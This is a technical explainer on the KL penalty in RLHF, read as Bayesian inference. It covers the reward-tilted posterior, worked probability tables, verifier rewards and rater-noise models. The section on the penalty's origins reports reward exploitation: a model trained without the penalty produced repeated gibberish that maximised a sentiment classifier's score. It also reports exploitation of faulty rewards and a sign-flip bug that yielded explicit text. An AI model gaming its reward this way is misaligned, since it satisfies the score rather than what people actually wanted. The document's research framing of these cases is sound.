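# The KL coefficient in RLHF as an inverse temperature on reward evidence

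## What does the KL coefficient do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers come closer to what people prefer. Developers collect judgments from human raters, fit a reward model that predicts those judgments with a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Most versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by the KL coefficient, β. A large β keeps the trained model near its starting point, and a small β lets the reward change it more. In *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls this penalty the most popular way of restraining training as of 2026, although some recent recipes for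 reasoning and tool-using models set the coefficient to zero.

The best possible result of penalised training has a simple formula in the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model acts as the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and 1/β sets how heavily the evidence counts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that this is the right way to understand the whole procedure.

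### Responses, raters and rewards

Given a prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over all possible responses y. It writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The penalty measures the model's drift from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually a frozen copy of a model that developers have already tuned to follow instructions.

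The reward has to come from people, who are poor at giving absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found early on that raters could not make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number, so they had raters pick the best of several responses instead. Their OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set the pattern for RLHF on language models.

Turning picks into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength and sets the probability that a rater prefers y1 to y2 at y1's share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is e raised to the power r, where r is the score, this becomes

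P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores split the raters evenly. A gap of one point predicts that 73% of picks go to the better response, and a gap of two points predicts 88%. To fit the scores, developers take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. Only differences in score matter, since adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the subject, calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

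The remaining ingredient is the divergence itself:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

E_π denotes an average over responses drawn from π, the model in training. To estimate the divergence, a developer samples responses from that model and averages the difference between their log-probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A response that the trained model writes e times (about 2.7 times) as often as the reference model would contributes one nat to the average. The order of the two models matters because the average is over the trained model's responses. The penalty is heavy when the trained model puts a lot of probability on text that is very unlikely under the reference model, and light when it only stops writing something it used to write.

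### The objective and its optimum

Training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is in reward points and the second is a number of nats times β, so β is a price: the number of reward points that one nat of drift must earn to pay for itself. Among all possible distributions, the one that maximises J is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

To get it, take the reference model, multiply the probability of every response by exp(r/β), and divide by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one again. This is the reward-tilted posterior. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that it is the optimum. Put the formula for π* into the definition of the divergence, then multiply by β and rearrange:

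KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

J(π) = β·[log Z − KL(π‖π*)]

The term log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is largest exactly when π = π*, where it equals β·log Z. The proof requires that β is positive and that the reward has an upper bound, which keeps Z finite.

The second line also applies to real training, where the network cannot represent every distribution. Dymetman points out that the identity holds for whatever set of distributions the network can represent, so the model in that set with the highest J is the one closest to π*. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means approaching a target that the reference model, the reward and β fix before training starts. A given run may not reach that target. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for one of their tasks by reweighting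 a large number of samples from the reference model. Their trained models still fell well short of it after two million training episodes, the number used in their main experiments, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### Three responses

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a prompt. Response A, its habitual answer, has prior probability 0.6 and reward 0. Response B has probability 0.3 and reward 1. Response C, which raters like best, has probability 0.1 and reward 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are e^0 = 1, e^1 = 2.72 and e^2 = 7.39. Multiplying them by the priors gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to Z = 2.15. Dividing by Z gives the new probabilities, 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The rest of the table repeats this calculation for other values of β.

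| β | 1/β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 10 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

As β shrinks, B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.38 and then falls to almost nothing, although its reward never changes. A response gains probability only while its reward is above the current average. B's reward is above the reference model's average, so B gains at first. It starts to lose probability once C's growing share raises the average above B's reward of 1.

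The table also lets us check that the posterior maximizes J. At β = 1, a model that always answers C gets the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log 10 = 2.30 nats, so J is −0.30. The reference model does better, with a reward of 0.50 and no KL penalty. The posterior has a reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, so its J is 0.77 (from unrounded figures), which equals log Z. At β = 0.1, the penalty for 2.30 nats is only 0.23, and always answering C gives a J that matches the optimum to three decimal places.

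A very large β returns the reference model, and a very small β leaves only the top-scoring response. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) illustrate the effect of a small β with several clusters of points in the plane and a reward that increases steadily to the right. As β falls towards zero, the optimal distribution moves further right and the original clusters lose their shape.

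Setting β to zero differs from making it very small when responses tie for the top reward. Suppose B and C both had reward 1 and A had 0. As β shrinks towards zero, the posterior approaches 0.75 on B and 0.25 on C, keeping their three-to-one ratio from the reference model. At β = 0 the reference model drops out of the objective, so every split of the probability between B and C scores the same, including putting all of it on one of them. Dymetman analyses this case because such ties are normal when an automatic correctness check gives a reward of 1 or 0.

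### Where the penalty came from, and text without it

The mathematics is older than its use on language models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the tilted formula to information theory papers of 1966 and 1975. In the 2000s, control theorists studied agents that maximise reward minus a penalty for deviating from a default behaviour, an approach called KL-control. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea to models that generate sequences, mainly music. A recurrent network trained on melodies could predict the next note, but its tunes wandered. The team kept a frozen copy of the network as the prior and trained another copy with rewards for following rules of music theory, maximising E[r]/c − KL. Their constant c is β, since dividing J by β gives the same expression. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than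 the original network's. The team used the penalty because they did not fully trust either source of guidance. Hand-written rules miss much of what makes a melody good, and a network trained on data alone had not learned to write a coherent one.

Ziegler and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model fitted to human choices, and the recurrent network with GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model. They subtracted β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each sampled response, which on average equals the KL penalty. They fixed β in some experiments and in others used a controller to adjust it during training to reach a chosen divergence. They used the penalty to keep the model's output varied and to keep the text within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because raters judged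 only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

They also trained the model without the KL penalty. Its task was to continue passages from novels, and its reward was the log-odds that the text was positive, as estimated by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The model continued three unrelated passages with the same string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% estimated probability of a positive review. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, made the gibberish vary ("Love this ride instantly tightly") but left the score about the same. The bonus did not bring back English because training had discarded the reference model's information about which strings are plausible, and rewarding randomness does not restore it.

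Korbak and colleagues argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, maximising it alone would put all the probability on the single best response. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from the exploitation of a faulty reward. The KL penalty guards against both, but it does not make the reward any better. An accident in Ziegler and colleagues' project illustrates this limit. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, while the KL penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce nothing else, whatever the prompt, and it did so in fluent English.

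### Temperature, inverse temperature and other uses of β

In statistical physics, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). In the reward-tilted posterior, β divides the reward the way temperature divides energy, so β is a temperature, and Korbak and colleagues call it one. The higher β is, the less the reward influences the posterior. The inverse temperature, λ = 1/β, is the weight on the reward in exp(λr).

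Physicists usually write β for the inverse temperature, and part of the machine learning literature follows them. Wang and colleagues write λ for the KL coefficient in their introduction, then use β for its inverse, in exp(βr), from the next section on. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also uses exp(βr). A β of 10 in those formulas is a β of 0.1 in the table above, and a reader who misses this will get the direction of the effect backwards. Xiong and colleagues write η for the coefficient. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, writes λ with a subscript KL and notes that in practice people often write β. A symbol that divides the reward in the exponent is the KL coefficient, and one that multiplies it is the inverse temperature. Below, β always means the coefficient and λ always means 1/β.

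The KL coefficient β differs from a chatbot's "temperature" setting, which rescales the model's own log-probabilities and involves no reward. Wang and colleagues combine the two in one formula, π_ref^α·exp(r/β) in the present notation, where α is an inverse temperature on the reference model. In the three-response example, setting α = 2 with no reward changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20, 0.02, making the model's most likely response even more likely. Halving β instead strengthens the effect of the reward, which favours C.

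Many papers also use β for a rater's rationality, written here as b. They assume that a person picks y1 over y2 with probability σ(b·(u(y1) − u(y2))), where u is how good each response truly is for that person. At b = 0 the rater is equally likely to pick either response, and at large b the rater almost always picks the better one. Rationality describes how people choose, whereas the KL coefficient is a setting that a developer picks.

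## How much evidence does a unit of reward carry?

In Bayes' rule, evidence enters as a likelihood, the probability of some event under each hypothesis. A reward is only a score, so it cannot serve as evidence until someone specifies which event it describes. Korbak and colleagues define such an event in the appendix to their paper, and that definition determines what β means.

### Conditioning on optimality

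Their event is "optimality", written O = 1, and a response y has it with probability

p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)).

A probability cannot be larger than 1, so the definition works only for rewards of 0 or less. Their example is a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. A text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive then has a reward of −0.11, a text with a 10% chance has a reward of −2.30, and taking the exponential recovers the two probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each response, given that the event happened:

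p(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)) / p(O = 1).

The denominator is the probability that a random response from the reference model is inoffensive. It corresponds to Z, and the whole expression is the reward-tilted posterior at β = 1.

The penalised objective follows from the same definition. Start from log p(O = 1), the log of the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)) over all responses. Multiply and divide each term by π(y), the response's probability under the model in training, so that the sum becomes an average over that model's responses. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), and therefore

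log p(O = 1) ≥ E_π[r] − KL(π‖π_ref).

The right-hand side is J with β = 1. Statisticians call it an evidence lower bound, and they call maximizing it variational inference. β is fixed at 1 here because the reward is a log-probability, which puts both terms in nats.

An RLHF reward model, by contrast, gives scores on both sides of 0, and its zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting a constant can bring the scores to 0 or below. The three responses in the earlier example had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting 2 from each makes their probabilities of optimality 0.14, 0.37 and 1. A random response from the reference model is then optimal with probability 0.29, and the posterior is still 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Subtracting 5 instead gives the same posterior, but a random response is now optimal with probability 0.015. For this kind of reward, only the ratio between two responses' probabilities of optimality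 is meaningful, because the absolute probabilities depend on the constant subtracted.

The scale of the scores is harder to repair. Korbak and colleagues take β = 1 in the appendix and remark that any other value can be absorbed into r by replacing it with r/β. This is algebraically valid, but it changes the probability of optimality for every response. Two developers who use the same reward model with different coefficients are therefore conditioning on different events. Neither the derivation nor the formula for the optimum, which holds for every positive β, gives a reason to prefer one event to the other. The Bayesian reading singles out β = 1 only when the reward is already a log-probability.

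### Odds and nats

Dividing the posterior probability of one response by that of another removes Z:

π*(y1)/π*(y2) = [π_ref(y1)/π_ref(y2)] · exp((r(y1) − r(y2))/β).

The posterior odds are the prior odds times a factor. The log of that factor, Δr/β, is the weight of evidence for y1 over y2, measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by 2.72, and 2.3 nats multiply them by ten. A point of reward therefore carries 1/β nats, and β is the number of reward points per nat. A one-point advantage multiplies the odds by 1.6 at β = 2 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

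In the three-response example, the reference model writes A six times as often as C, so C starts log 6 = 1.79 nats behind. C's reward is two points higher, which is worth 2/β nats. At β = 2 that is one nat, and A stays ahead. At β = 1 it is two nats, and C ends slightly ahead, with probability 0.34 to A's 0.28. The two are equally likely at β = 1.12. If C had started a million times less likely than A, it would have been 13.8 nats behind, and the same two points would have put it ahead only at a β below about 0.145.

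Suppose a developer computes the posterior at β = 1, makes it the new reference model, and updates on the same reward again. The two factors of exp(r) multiply to exp(2r), the same factor that β = 0.5 gives in one update. In general, setting β = 1/n treats one reward as n independent observations that all agree. For the two texts with a 90% and a 10% chance of being inoffensive, the evidence multiplies the odds between them by 9 at β = 1, and by 9 to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion, at β = 0.1. The larger update would be correct if ten independent judges had all passed the text, each with the stated probability, but it is far too strong if the reward is one score from one classifier.

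A β above 1 discounts the evidence. At β = 2, the odds between the two texts change by a factor of 3, the square root of 9, as though the classifier had supplied half an observation. Statisticians temper a likelihood like this when they don't fully trust it.

This way of counting evidence also applies across the stages of alignment. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes alignment as conditioning on successive pieces of evidence, with each posterior serving as the next prior. A model trained on human feedback from the start is the prior for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model is the prior for prompting and RLHF. The count is correct as long as each stage adds evidence that the earlier stages lacked. If two stages use the same reward model, the combined update counts its evidence twice and is stronger than you would expect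 from either stage's coefficient.

### The two limits

At one extreme of β, every reward difference carries zero nats and the prior is unchanged, while at the other it carries unlimited nats, which conditions the reference model on getting the highest reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the second case, with no KL penalty, as an infinite update on an observation, as if the observation were "absolute truth".

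Some preferences are absolute. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. The target is then the reference model with all cursing responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. In the optimality reading, a cursing response has probability zero of being optimal, so its reward is minus infinity. Dividing minus infinity by β changes nothing, so β drops out of the posterior here and matters only for evidence that is less than certain.

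### Verdicts of correct or incorrect

The arithmetic is simplest when the reward is a 1 or 0 from an automatic check of code or mathematics. Every correct response then has a one-point advantage over every incorrect one, so a verdict is worth 1/β nats. Dymetman works out the consequences. Let A₁ be the reference model's pass rate, meaning the total probability that it gives to correct responses, and let μ be the pass rate of the posterior. The update multiplies the weight of correct responses by e^(1/β) and leaves the weight of incorrect ones alone:

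μ = A₁·e^(1/β) / (1 − A₁ + A₁·e^(1/β)).

In log-odds, where log-odds(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the same relation is a sum:

log-odds(μ) = log-odds(A₁) + 1/β.

The KL divergence from the reference model has a formula too. The update does not change the proportions among correct responses, or those among incorrect ones, so the divergence is the same as between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability μ and the other with probability A₁:

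KL = μ·log(μ/A₁) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/(1 − A₁)).

For a given reference model, any one of β, μ and the KL divergence determines the other two, if the target is at least A₁. The table shows the values needed to reach a pass rate of 0.9. Dymetman gives the coefficients for reference models that pass 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, and the other entries follow from the formulas.

| Reference pass rate A₁ | Evidence needed for μ = 0.9 (nats) | β | KL at μ = 0.9 (nats) | KL as μ approaches 1 (nats) |
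|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 0.15 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.11 |

The evidence and KL columns are both in nats, but the evidence compares one correct response with one incorrect one, while the KL is an average over everything the updated model writes. The KL is at most −log A₁, so a model that already answers correctly half the time needs to move only 0.69 nats to answer correctly every time.

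Far smaller coefficients barely restrain the update. At β = 0.001, a correct verdict is worth 1,000 nats and multiplies the odds of passing by about 10^434. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, the trained model can pass every time, raising the reward by 0.9 with a KL penalty of at most 0.001 × 2.30 = 0.0023. Suppose that 99% of passing responses are truly correct, as are 1% of failing ones, perhaps because they gave the right answer in an unexpected format. Conditioning on a response being truly correct (O = 1) then multiplies the odds of passing by 99, which is 4.6 nats, and the matching coefficient is 0.22. A coefficient of 0.001 would fit a checker for which fewer than one in 10^434 rejected responses is truly correct.

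The posterior at such a small β is nearly identical to what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its incorrect responses removed. Correct responses keep their reference odds, as the tied responses B and C did earlier, because the evidence between them is zero nats. But the filtered model cannot replace the posterior as the training target, because it gives incorrect responses zero probability. The posterior at any positive β gives them some probability, as does any ordinary language model, so KL(π‖filtered model) is infinite for all these models and cannot be used to distinguish good ones from bad ones. Dymetman also argues that when β is small, a network unable to represent the filtered model can collapse onto a few correct answers.

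*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with unreliable checkers and finds that the outcome depends on the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If a checker passes wrong answers as often as right ones, this difference is zero, and more training does not help. β scales the nats of evidence in a verdict, but this checker's verdicts carry zero nats, whatever the value of β. If the difference is negative, more training can make the model worse. A KL penalty can prevent extreme collapse in these cases, but it cannot make a misleading checker informative.

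### Setting a pass rate instead of a coefficient

Dymetman argues that developers should think in terms of the target pass rate μ. A μ of 0.9 means that 90% of outputs should pass, whatever the reference model, but reaching it requires β = 0.23 with one model and β = 0.45 with another. Comparing reference models at a fixed β therefore mixes the effect of the target with the effect of each model's starting strength.

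That argument is convincing if the coefficient is a way of specifying an outcome, but there is a case for a fixed β if the reward is evidence. Suppose one checker grades every prompt in a training set and is equally reliable on each. A Bayesian would give every verdict the same weight and let the posteriors differ because the priors differ. At β = 0.45, a verdict of "correct" multiplies the odds of passing by about 9. A prompt that the reference model passes 1% of the time rises to about 8%, a prompt at 10% rises to 50%, and a prompt at 50% rises to 90%. Varying β to reach 90% on all three would give a verdict on the hardest prompt about three times as many nats as a verdict on the easiest, even though the checker is no more reliable there. A developer who wants a particular pass rate therefore has to accept that the weight of a verdict will depend on how hard the prompt is.

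Using μ also has a practical drawback, as Dymetman acknowledges. A coefficient can be put directly into the objective, but a target pass rate must first be converted into one, which requires an estimate of A₁. Dymetman suggests running the checker on a batch of samples from the reference model and computing β from the result. The estimate need not be very precise, because β depends on A₁ only through a logarithm. If the true rate is 1% and the estimate is 2%, a target of 90% yields an actual rate of 82%. But if the reference model almost never solves a prompt, the batch may contain no correct answers, and the formula then can't give a usable β.

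Some training methods produce a running estimate of the pass rate as a by-product. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, study one that trains an estimate of the normaliser Z(x) for each prompt alongside the language model. Their reference is the model just before each update, and they prove that β·log Z then equals that model's pass rate plus a KL term between the two successive versions. In one run with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the KL term multiplied by β stayed below 0.004, so they dropped it. They use the estimates to pick prompts that the model solves about half the time, not to set β. Because the estimates follow the model as it changes, they match the A₁ of the original reference model only at the start of training.

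### Building the reward as a likelihood

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the Bayesian view offered "limited guidance" on choosing hyperparameters, which include β. Their derivation explains the form of the KL penalty and gives the value β would have if the reward were a log-probability, but it doesn't provide a way to convert an arbitrary score into a log-probability.

Developers can instead design the reward so that no conversion is needed. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the log of their answer as the reward. At β = 1, the odds of an output rated 0.9 over one rated 0.3 would then rise by a factor of 3, the ratio of the two ratings. Where such estimates are unavailable, they recommend at least bounding the reward to limit the size of the update. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, the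 odds between any two responses can change by at most a factor of exp(R/β). The proposal depends on people giving sensible probabilities, and small errors near zero have large effects. Rating an output 0.001 instead of 0.01 lowers its reward by 2.3 nats.

*From Label Priors to Task Evidence* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a log-likelihood as the reward. It trains a small model to select a few frames from a long video so that a larger, frozen model can answer a question about it. The prior comes from frames that people marked as important, and the reward is the log of the probability that the frozen model assigns to the correct answer after seeing the selected frames. Because this reward is a real log-likelihood, Bayes' rule gives a KL coefficient of 1. The team adds an adjustable β to control the strength of the penalty and make training more stable, and calls the result a tempered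 posterior. It then subtracts the average reward of each group of samples and divides by the group's standard deviation. The reward is then no longer in nats, so a coefficient of 1 no longer gives the exact Bayesian update. Relative to the original log-likelihood, the effective KL coefficient is β times the standard deviation, which varies from one question to the next.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) keeps the Bayesian form for rewards that are not likelihoods, but treats exp(r/β) as a pseudo-likelihood rather than a probability. Fan calls the result a Gibbs posterior, the product of a generalised Bayesian update that uses a score in place of a log-probability. On this view, shaping the reward amounts to designing the likelihood, and β sets how concentrated the posterior is. Fan lists shifting the reward as a way to change the likelihood ratio,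 but the odds form shows that adding the same constant to every response's reward has no effect. Rescaling the reward, or shifting some responses' rewards relative to others, does change the ratio.

Fan warns that rewards that are too sharp or poorly calibrated produce a posterior that overlaps little with the reference model, leading to unstable training and over-optimisation. The effective sample size measures this overlap. Each sample from the reference model gets a weight of exp(r/β), and the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 100 samples in the three-response example, it is 87 at β = 2 and 10 at β = 0.1, because at the smaller value only the ten or so copies of C still carry much weight. With real text, the highest-scoring response may appear once in the batch or not at all, and a few samples then determine the whole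 update. Multiplying every reward by 20 at β = 2 would have the same effect as cutting β to 0.1, so a developer cannot judge whether a coefficient is small without knowing how far apart the rewards are.

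## Can the raters' own noise fix the unit of evidence?

An RLHF reward model has a natural scale because the Bradley–Terry model ties the score gap between two responses to the share of raters who pick the higher-scoring one. Score gaps are therefore log-odds, and the weight of evidence in Bayes' rule is also measured in log-odds. This suggests that β = 1 is the natural coefficient, but whether it is depends on what the raters' noise consists of.

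### A model of noisy choice

The standard model of an unreliable chooser is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks option c with probability proportional to exp(b·u(c)), where u is utility and b is the person's rationality. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applied this rule to many kinds of human feedback, including comparisons, demonstrations and switching a robot off. When a rater compares two responses, the probability of picking y1 over y2 is σ(b·(u(y1) − u(y2))), which is the Bradley–Terry model with rater rationality b.

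The exponential follows from an assumption the psychologist R. Duncan Luce made in 1959, that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options does not depend on what else is on offer. If people choose tea twice as often as coffee, they still do so when juice joins the menu. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a version of the proof. Suppose that the ratio is an increasing function ψ of the difference in utility alone. For three options, the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C equals the ratio of A to C, so ψ(d1)·ψ(d2) = ψ(d1 + d2), where d1 is the utility difference between A and B and d2 is the difference between B and C. Only an exponential satisfies this, so ψ(d) = exp(b·d). The argument needs at least three options, but RLHF raters usually compare two responses. Pitis notes that Luce's assumption then allows any increasing curve, not just the logistic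 one.

Economists derive the same rule by assuming that people choose the option with the highest utility after a random error is added to each. The errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) models RLHF raters this way. If the noise has scale τ, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, and the rater prefers y1 with probability σ((u(y1) − u(y2))/τ). Rationality b is therefore 1/τ. Pitis cites a 1977 theorem by Yellott that, with three or more options, no other independent additive noise satisfies Luce's assumption.

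Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann rule by assuming a person who settles for "good enough" and falls short of the best option by ε on average. Of the many patterns of choice with that average shortfall, they select the one with the highest entropy because it adds no other assumption about the person. This pattern is the Boltzmann rule, with exactly one b for each ε. With two options of utility 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.1 means the person picks the better option 90% of the time, which gives b = log 9 ≈ 2.2. A shortfall of 0.3 gives b ≈ 0.85, and a shortfall of 0.5 gives b = 0, meaning the person chooses at random. Above 0.5, b is negative and the person tends to pick the worse option.

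### The ratio b/β

Now suppose a developer fits a reward model to raters like these. The raters prefer y1 with probability σ(b·(u(y1) − u(y2))), and the reward model predicts σ(r(y1) − r(y2)). With enough comparisons and a flexible enough network the two agree on every pair. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so the quantities inside it must agree as well, and

r = b·u + constant.

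Putting this into the reward-tilted posterior removes the constant and leaves

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((b/β)·u(x,y)).

Utility enters only through the ratio b/β, so doubling both b and β changes nothing. Pitis concludes that tuning the reward scale and the KL coefficient separately wastes effort, because a search over their ratio covers every case. Pitis adds that any claim about the "right" temperature is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the reward.

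More reliable raters therefore move the model further at the same β. Suppose a careful team picks the better of two responses 90% of the time and a hurried team picks it 70% of the time. At β = 0.5, the careful team's reward model multiplies the odds between the responses by 81, while the hurried team's multiplies them by 5.4 for the same two responses. This is reasonable if the reward is evidence, since judgments from people who are usually right deserve more weight. But a developer who upgrades the rating team and leaves β alone also makes the update much stronger. Keeping the factor at 5.4 with the careful team would require raising β to 1.3.

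### Reading the coefficient in raters' odds

If a share p of raters prefers y1 to y2, the fitted gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and the update multiplies the odds of y1 over y2 by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

At β = 1, training multiplies the model's odds of writing y1 rather than y2 by the raters' odds of preferring y1. If 70% of raters prefer y1, that factor is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With a smaller β, the factor is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

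| Raters who prefer y1 | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.1 | Factor at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 7.4 | 23,000 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4,800 | 2.5 × 10^18 |
| 90% | 9 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^47 |

At β = 0.02, even a 51–49 split changes the odds by a factor of seven, and a 70–30 split overwhelms almost any prior.

Real raters often disagree about as much as in the last two rows. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier RLHF projects with trained labellers. If opinion divided in the same proportion on every pair of responses, 76% and 87% of people, respectively, would prefer the more popular response. A typical comparison would then carry 1.1 to 1.9 nats at β = 1, and 56 to 94 nats at β = 0.02.

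These conversions hold only while the reward keeps its scale from the Bradley–Terry fit. Training code that normalises rewards to a standard spread changes that scale, so a unit of reward no longer corresponds to the same odds in raters' choices.

### What would a rater have to do?

Bayes' rule needs the probability of the same event under each response, and no one observes "optimality". A concrete candidate is the event that a rater prefers the response, with score r, to a fixed opponent with score r₀. Its probability is σ(r − r₀) = exp(r − r₀)/(1 + exp(r − r₀)). This is close to exp(r − r₀) only when the opponent scores much higher than the response, because the denominator is then close to 1.

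When 70% of raters prefer response y1 to response y2, how much evidence a win provides depends on the opponent. If the opponent is five points better than y2, y1 beats it 1.5% of the time and y2 beats it 0.67% of the time, a ratio of 2.31, which is close to the 2.33 that the exponential gives. If the opponent is as good as y2, y1 wins 70% of the time and y2 wins 50%, so a win multiplies the odds in favor of y1 by only 1.4. If the opponent is five points worse than y2, both responses win more than 99% of the time, so a win is almost no evidence.

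A coefficient of 1/n would then correspond to winning n independent comparisons. At β = 0.1, the posterior is approximately the reference model conditioned on ten straight wins against a far better opponent. If the opponent scored five points above y2, even y1 would win all ten less than once in 10^18 attempts. Ten wins against an opponent as good as y2 would multiply the odds of y1 over y2 by 1.4^10, or 29, far below the 4,800 in the table. Evidence from real comparisons also levels off, because once a response beats the opponent nearly every time, a higher score barely changes its chance of winning. The exponential keeps adding 1/β nats for every extra point.

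One event has a probability exactly proportional to exp(r(y)), though it couldn't be arranged in practice. Suppose a rater sees every possible response to the prompt and picks one by Luce's rule, so that the chance of picking y is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all responses. The reference model independently writes a response. If we keep only the cases where the two match, those responses follow the reward-tilted posterior at β = 1. For β = 1/n, n raters must all independently pick the response that the model wrote.

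This event needs no opponent or arbitrary constant, but it extends Luce's assumption from pairs of responses to all possible texts, where the assumption can fail badly. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase each other. Luce's rule gives the paraphrases 91% of the picks and the one distinct response 9%, because it treats every wording as a separate option. A person who sees only two different ideas might well pick each one half the time.

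### Why b stays hidden

Comparisons reveal only the product b·u, because doubling every utility and halving b predicts exactly the same choices. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in games, where a highly rational player with low stakes looks the same as an erratic player with high stakes. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on merging models to suit individual users, removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights on its reward components to add up to 1. This makes b computable, but the unit comes from that convention rather than from the raters.

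The raters' noise is also the only source of information about how much better one response is than another. A perfectly reliable rater always picks the better response, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the picks reveal only an ordering. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) proves a related result for players in a game, whose utilities become impossible to learn as the players approach perfect rationality. In RLHF, a reward model fitted to perfectly consistent raters has no finite best scale, because widening the gaps between rewards always improves the fit. At any fixed β, the evidence then grows without limit.

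Finding b requires something from outside the comparisons, such as money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) models people who compare allocations that include known payments, which are multiplied by b in the choice probability. How sharply people respond to an extra dollar therefore gives b per dollar.

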